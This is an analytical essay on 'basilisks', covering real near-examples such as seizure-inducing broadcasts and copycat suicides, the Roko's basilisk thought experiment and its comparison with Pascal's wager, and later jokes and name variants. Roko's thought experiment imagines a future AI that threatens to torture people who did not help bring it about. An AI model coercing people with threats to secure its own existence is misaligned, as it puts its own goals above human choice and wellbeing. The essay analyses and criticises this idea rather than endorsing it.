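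### Has anyone found a real one?

Strictly defined, a basilisk is an idea that seriously harms people in general simply because they understand it, whether or not they believe it. Langford's images kill people who merely see them, so they meet this definition only if, as the *comp.basilisk FAQ* describes, the picture delivers a lethal thought. Real-world examples that come even that close are hard to find.

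Some sights do injure people. In photosensitive epilepsy, flickering lights or certain geometric patterns can trigger seizures. Bostrom's best-known example is an episode of a Japanese cartoon, broadcast in 1997, that used a strobe effect to show an explosion. Between 5% and 10% of viewers had mild symptoms, and ambulances took 685 children to hospital, though there were no reports of lasting damage. The strobe affected the children's brains without persuading them of anything, much as a BLIT image would. But it harmed only a minority of viewers, and the harm came from the light, so anyone can read about the episode and understand exactly how it worked without risking a seizure.

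Bostrom adds that some of the viewers may have had epidemic hysteria. If so, their illness was closer to a basilisk's effect than the seizures were, because it came from an idea about the broadcast. But it still wouldn't meet the strict definition, which excludes harm that depends on belief.

Adversarial patches also come close to deserving the name. These printed patterns cause an image-recognition system to misidentify what is in front of it, and a commenter on Mowshowitz's review called them "a kind of machine basilisk". The comparison fits Langford's interest in the failings of pattern-recognition software, but a patch normally produces a wrong answer and leaves the system running.

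The most serious real harm comes from stories about suicide. Bostrom describes the "Werther effect", named after the hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. He writes that a wave of suicides among young men swept Europe after the book came out in 1774. Several later studies found a link between media coverage of prominent suicides and copycat deaths. Such stories do appear to contribute to some readers' deaths, but most readers are unharmed, so the danger depends heavily on who is reading. Bostrom classifies the effect under the influence of bad role models. The remedy is careful reporting and care for vulnerable people, neither of which requires a general ban on knowledge.

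People who believe in stronger basilisks have had trouble producing them. In another LessWrong discussion, a user claimed some skill with basilisks, and someone challenged them to show three. The user replied that showing them would be a bad idea, but named the Roko affair, some gory fan fiction about *My Little Pony* and a YouTube video. Upsetting fiction can stay with a reader, but if that made it a basilisk, the word would apply to all good horror fiction.

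One good reason why examples might be missing is that an idea that worked instantly might vanish with the first person to think of it. A commenter in the 2011 discussion joked that the only basilisks that are easy to create are those that stop their victims from spreading them. Someone else wondered whether a universal basilisk would kill its discoverer.

This could hide only a very fast basilisk that nobody had written down. If the discoverer left notes, the notes would harm one reader after another until somebody noticed what the victims had in common. A slower idea would have time to spread by conversation, leaving even more victims to compare. Medical researchers have noticed subtler patterns, including the copycat suicides. The lack of any such cluster is good evidence, though not proof, that no known idea meets the strict definition.

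## How do "X's basilisk" and the jokes work?

Like "Pascal's wager", "Roko's basilisk" combines the name of the person who put an argument forward with a noun for the argument. People making jokes can put another name in front of "basilisk" or play on the sound of "Roko's". The new phrase's meaning depends on what they take a basilisk to be, and that has changed since 2010.

### From the argument to the AI

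The LessWrong users who wrote about "basilisks" in 2010 meant ideas that might harm a reader. Many people now use the word for the machine that does the punishing in the Roko's basilisk thought experiment. Wiktionary's entry *Roko's basilisk* first defines the term as "A hypothetical, otherwise benevolent artificial intelligence of the future", and only then mentions the thought experiment. Yet the three books it quotes, published between 2020 and 2023, all use the name for the thought experiment. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* also opens with the thought experiment, so writers still use the older sense, at least when they define the term.

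The newer sense, in which the basilisk is the AI itself, is clearest when the basilisk speaks. In *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the journalist Tom Chivers writes that "the Basilisk is saying" it won't torture a copy of your mind if you work to bring it about quickly, an offer only the AI could make. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, reproduces the passage via Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs. Brown introduces it as being about "a future AI called 'Basilisk'", as if that were the machine's name.

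The shift is easy to understand, because someone who has never read Langford knows a basilisk only as a monster, and the monster in Roko's story is the AI. But the change can remove the feature that gave the argument its name, which is that learning about the AI puts people in danger. In the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer called Gilfoyle gives Roko's basilisk as his reason for working on an AI. He expects future machines to "punish those of us who did not help them get there". He doesn't say that people who have never heard of the machines are safe. If the machines punished everyone who failed to help, nobody would be safer for not knowing about them.

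### Pascal's basilisk

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* has a section headed "Pascal's basilisk", which replaces Roko's name with that of a 17th-century mathematician. The anthropologist Beth Singler made the same substitution in the title of an article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own as "implicit religion", and notes its tension with the avowed atheism of the people who discussed the basilisk.

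Pascal argued for believing in God by calculating the expected gain. If God exists with probability *p*, a Christian life means giving up something of finite value *c*, and heaven has infinite value, then the expected gain from believing is *p* × ∞ − *c*. This is infinite however unlikely God is, as long as *p* is above zero.

The calculation for Roko's AI looks similar, but the punishment, *S*, is very large rather than infinite. Giving makes sense only if *p* × *S* is greater than *c*, so the probability matters. When Roko expressed regret in December 2010, he described the chance of the harm he feared as "not a very small one" and suggested something like 1 in 500. At those odds, giving up all your spare money would be worthwhile if the punishment were more than 500 times as bad as losing the money and giving were certain to prevent it.

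The two arguments also differ in that Pascal's calls for belief and Roko's for donations. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists the main objections to Pascal, including the difficulty of making yourself believe something because belief would benefit you. Roko's argument avoids this problem, because a frightened sceptic can still donate. Pascal also offers the hope of heaven, whereas in Roko's post donors only escape punishment.

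The most important difference for the word is that Roko's AI would leave alone people who have never heard the argument, while Pascal's God might judge them anyway. Telling people about the wager doesn't create the danger and may help them avoid it, so the wager isn't a basilisk in the older sense. "Pascal's basilisk" works better in the newer sense, as a name for a power that punishes people who fail to serve it.

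### The many-gods objection

The best-known reply to Pascal is that he considered only one god. Another god might punish exactly the people who believe because they hope for a reward. The philosopher Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, writes that this objection is perhaps the most common view of where the wager goes wrong, though he disputes its most ambitious version.

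The same objection works against Roko's argument. RationalWiki's example is AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which hates humanity for giving it a tortured existence and keeps five people alive to torment. If something like AM were on the way, the people who helped build it might have the most to fear. In Roth's very short story *Roko's Wager* (2022), the Basilisk takes revenge on those who brought it "into this world of boredom and pain", leaving Silicon Valley short of AI developers. Roth's title puts Roko's name before Pascal's noun, the reverse of RationalWiki's heading. According to RationalWiki, Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager in 2020 and thought that the many-gods objection defeated both.

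Let *q* be the probability of an AI that punishes donors as severely as Roko's punishes everyone else. The expected gain from giving is then (*p* − *q*) × *S* − *c*. If the two AIs are equally likely, the threats cancel and the donor just loses the money. If Roko's is even slightly more likely, a large enough *S* could still make giving worthwhile.

A defender of the argument could say that an AI that wants helpers is more likely than one that resents them, because most goals are easier to achieve for an AI that exists sooner, and resenting helpers would require an unusual motive. Users also discussed the objection in a LessWrong thread, *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*. One asked whether anybody had written it down "in a rigorous way". Another agreed that many superintelligent AIs were possible but doubted that many would physically exist.

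This weakens the claim that the threats cancel exactly, but it doesn't show what anyone should do. Two AIs that both wanted to exist sooner might each punish people for helping the other, and a donor can't give everything to both. To obey, the donor would have to know which one was coming and what it wanted. LessWrong had its own name, "Pascal's mugging", for arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome overrides everything else, and regarded giving in to them as a mistake.

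### Rococo, Rosko and the sex basilisk

The most famous variation is a pun by the musician Grimes, who in 2015 created a character named Rococo Basilisk for the video of her song "Flesh Without Blood". The name combines "Roko" with "rococo", the ornate French style of the 18th century. Stereogum's *Elon Musk Is Dating Grimes?* (2018) quotes her explanation that an AI will torture the character forever, "but she's also kind of like Marie Antoinette". "Basilisk" here refers to the AI's victim rather than to the argument or the AI.

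Elon Musk thought of the same pun three years later. Fox News' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk is quietly dating musician Grimes*, which carries a report from the gossip column Page Six, says that the couple met online after he discovered that she had already made the joke he was planning to tweet. On 7 May 2018 he tweeted it anyway, writing just "Rococo basilisk". Vice reported the tweet as "Rococo's Basilisk", and *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date* (2018), on Space.com, also made the pun possessive. The Conversation, however, gave Grimes's version correctly. Perhaps the Vice and Space.com writers added the "'s" because they were used to "Roko's basilisk", although one could have copied the other.

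Other variations are more obscure. Backrooms Wiki's *Entity 41-FR*, part of a collaborative horror fiction, describes deformed snakes called "Rosko's basilisks". The name adds one letter to Roko's, and "basilisk" again refers to a reptile. In an online discussion thread, someone imagined a future human mind powerful enough to reach into the past, like the Kwisatz Haderach in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. It would reward people who had helped bring it about, which would give everyone a reason to have as much sex as possible, in case one of their children turned out to be that mind. The poster called this a "sex basilisk", and someone replied with the name "Porkin's Basilisk", from a crude slang word for sex.

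| Phrase | What comes before "basilisk" | What the basilisk is |
|---|---|---|
| Langford Basilisk (1995) | The writer who invented it | A harmful image |
| Roko's basilisk (2011) | The person who posted the argument | The argument, and later the AI |
| Pascal's basilisk (by 2021) | An earlier thinker | Best read as a power that punishes |
| Rococo Basilisk (2015) | A pun on Roko | The AI's victim |
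| Rococo basilisk (2018) | The same pun | Unclear from two words |
| Rosko's basilisk (undated) | Roko's name, altered | A snake-like animal |
| Sex basilisk, Porkin's Basilisk (undated) | The subject, then a pun on it | A future power that rewards and punishes |

None of the variations made after Roko's post clearly names an idea that is dangerous to know. People who want that meaning tend to put an article before "basilisk", as Zvi Mowshowitz did when he called the drowning child argument "a Basilisk".

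### Who are the jokes about?

The *xkcd* strip of November 2014 is about a superintelligent AI that likes being in its box. When a character opens the box and shakes it out, it demands to go back in. The basilisk appears only in the title text, a caption that pops up when a reader points at the picture. The speaker there is working on an AI that will forever torment everyone who "failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people". The strip's page on the fan site explain xkcd, *1450*, offers two interpretations. Either the cartoonist, Randall Munroe, is recommending mockery and has reversed the threat to enforce it, or he thinks some people really are trying to build Roko's AI. The reversal is enough to explain the joke. It is also a good statement of the many-gods objection, since anyone who obeys Roko's AI risks punishment by Munroe's.

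The targets are "the Roko's Basilisk people", and LessWrong's users assumed that this meant them. In the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, someone warned that anyone who posts about the basilisk will have to live in a universe where "every other damn post is about the Basilisk". A user who saw the trap too late was told, "You've been rokorolled", a play on "rickrolling", the prank of tricking people into opening a Rick Astley video. Yudkowsky made a similar joke that year, predicting that superintelligences would condemn people who talk about the basilisk to "an eternity of forum posts" about it. These jokes replace the imaginary torture with the tedium that the ban had produced. RationalWiki quotes Jay Rishel, who compared the basilisk to a grown-up version of The Game, which people lose whenever they think about it.

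Another user proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. The user wanted to "reclaim" "our involuntary mascot" and suggested that anyone who accused LessWrong of being terrified could be offered one. Someone replied that, to be faithful to the argument, MIRI should send the toys to people who *didn't* donate. Someone else preferred empty boxes labeled "Don't look!" The joke about non-donors uses the newer sense of "basilisk", in which the AI punishes people who don't donate, while the boxes use the older sense, in which looking is dangerous.

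Some people did not want to join in the jokes. One user was annoyed that many *xkcd* readers would learn about the problem of containing an AI alongside a much less important idea that the comic made fun of. Yudkowsky said that he had earlier banned some people from a LessWrong Facebook group for stupid comments, and that the "hur hur basilisk mockery" crowd was a legitimate target. One of the people he had banned replied that they had spent months wondering what they had done wrong. Yudkowsky's explanation was unlikely to help, since the mockery was largely about his habit of deleting things.

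The title of Elizabeth Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* instead targets neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that grew up online. It puts "a basilisk" directly after the movement's name, like a description, which suggests the older sense of the word, with the ideology itself as the harmful idea. The movement had some contact with Roko's argument. Michael Anissimov, formerly MIRI's advocacy director, told fellow neoreactionaries in 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously, according to RationalWiki. Nick Land, a philosopher associated with neoreaction, admired Yudkowsky's furious reply to Roko as one of "the most gloriously gone texts of modern times".

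The basilisk has also become a way to criticize the technology industry. In *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026), Albert Burneko responds to two Anthropic engineers who had written that AI might kill everyone. He argues that people in the industry who make such predictions mostly want the public to accept AI as inevitable, and he sees the same "basic trick" in Roko's basilisk. He says both treat the future as fixed and leave out the possibility that people could collectively refuse to build the AI.

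Burneko is right that the argument has a weakness, because the threat depends on somebody eventually building the AI. If everyone refused, nobody would be punished. But Roko had argued against building such an AI. Burneko's comparison with the engineers is weaker. They said that AI might kill people regardless of what those people had done, which gives nobody a selfish reason to help build it. Burneko also acknowledges that one of the engineers, Jacob Coxon, had quit.

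The mildest of the 2026 jokes came in June, when Tom McGrath remarked that unkind posts about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were bad from a basilisk point of view. The offence is now rudeness rather than failing to save the world, and the joke is mainly at the expense of people who are polite to chatbots just in case. The idea also predates Roko's post. A line in Greg Egan's 2008 story "Crystal Nights" updates Pascal's wager by recommending that people flatter every transhumanist within reach, "just in case one of them turns into God".

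Critics of basilisk jokes usually complain that they attribute to LessWrong a belief that most of its users rejected. The site's own wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, notes that writers who said most users believed it had offered no evidence except the moderators' behaviour. It also quotes the LessWrong user Gwern, who found it funny that everyone seemed to know who the basilisk affected when "they don't know any such people".

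This is a fair answer to West Coast Stat Views, which refers to terrified "True Believers" and says rationalists are as flaky as "your grandmother's best biscuits". In the passage the blog quotes, Brown at least mentions that some people who worry about AI say they don't believe any version of the argument. It is also a fair answer to *xkcd* if "the Roko's Basilisk people" means LessWrong as a whole. But it doesn't answer the jokes about the ban, because Yudkowsky did impose it, or McGrath's remark, which doesn't depend on anyone believing anything.

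### Is it a snowclone?

"X's basilisk" isn't clearly a productive snowclone, meaning a phrase with a slot that different speakers keep filling in ways listeners understand without help. "Rococo" and "Rosko's" work because they sound like "Roko's", so they are puns on that name rather than evidence that the slot is open to others. "Porkin's Basilisk" makes little sense without the comment it was written in reply to.

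"Pascal's basilisk" is a better example, but it could equally belong to the "Pascal's X" family. That family also includes the original wager, LessWrong's "Pascal's mugging", and "Pascal's scams", Nick Szabo's name for schemes that trade on tiny chances of huge consequences. On this evidence, "Pascal's X" is at least as productive a pattern as "X's basilisk". Writers have also kept Roko's name and changed the noun, as Roth and Michael Blackbourn did. Blackbourn followed the novel *Roko's Basilisk* with *Roko's Labyrinth*.

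There seem to be no figures on how often people use the "X's basilisk" formula, and a few examples from web searches can't show how people use it in private chats or unindexed posts. Still, searches for obvious candidates such as "Altman's basilisk", "Thiel's basilisk" and "Grok's basilisk" found no examples. For now, the formula looks more like a running joke about Roko's name than an established snowclone.
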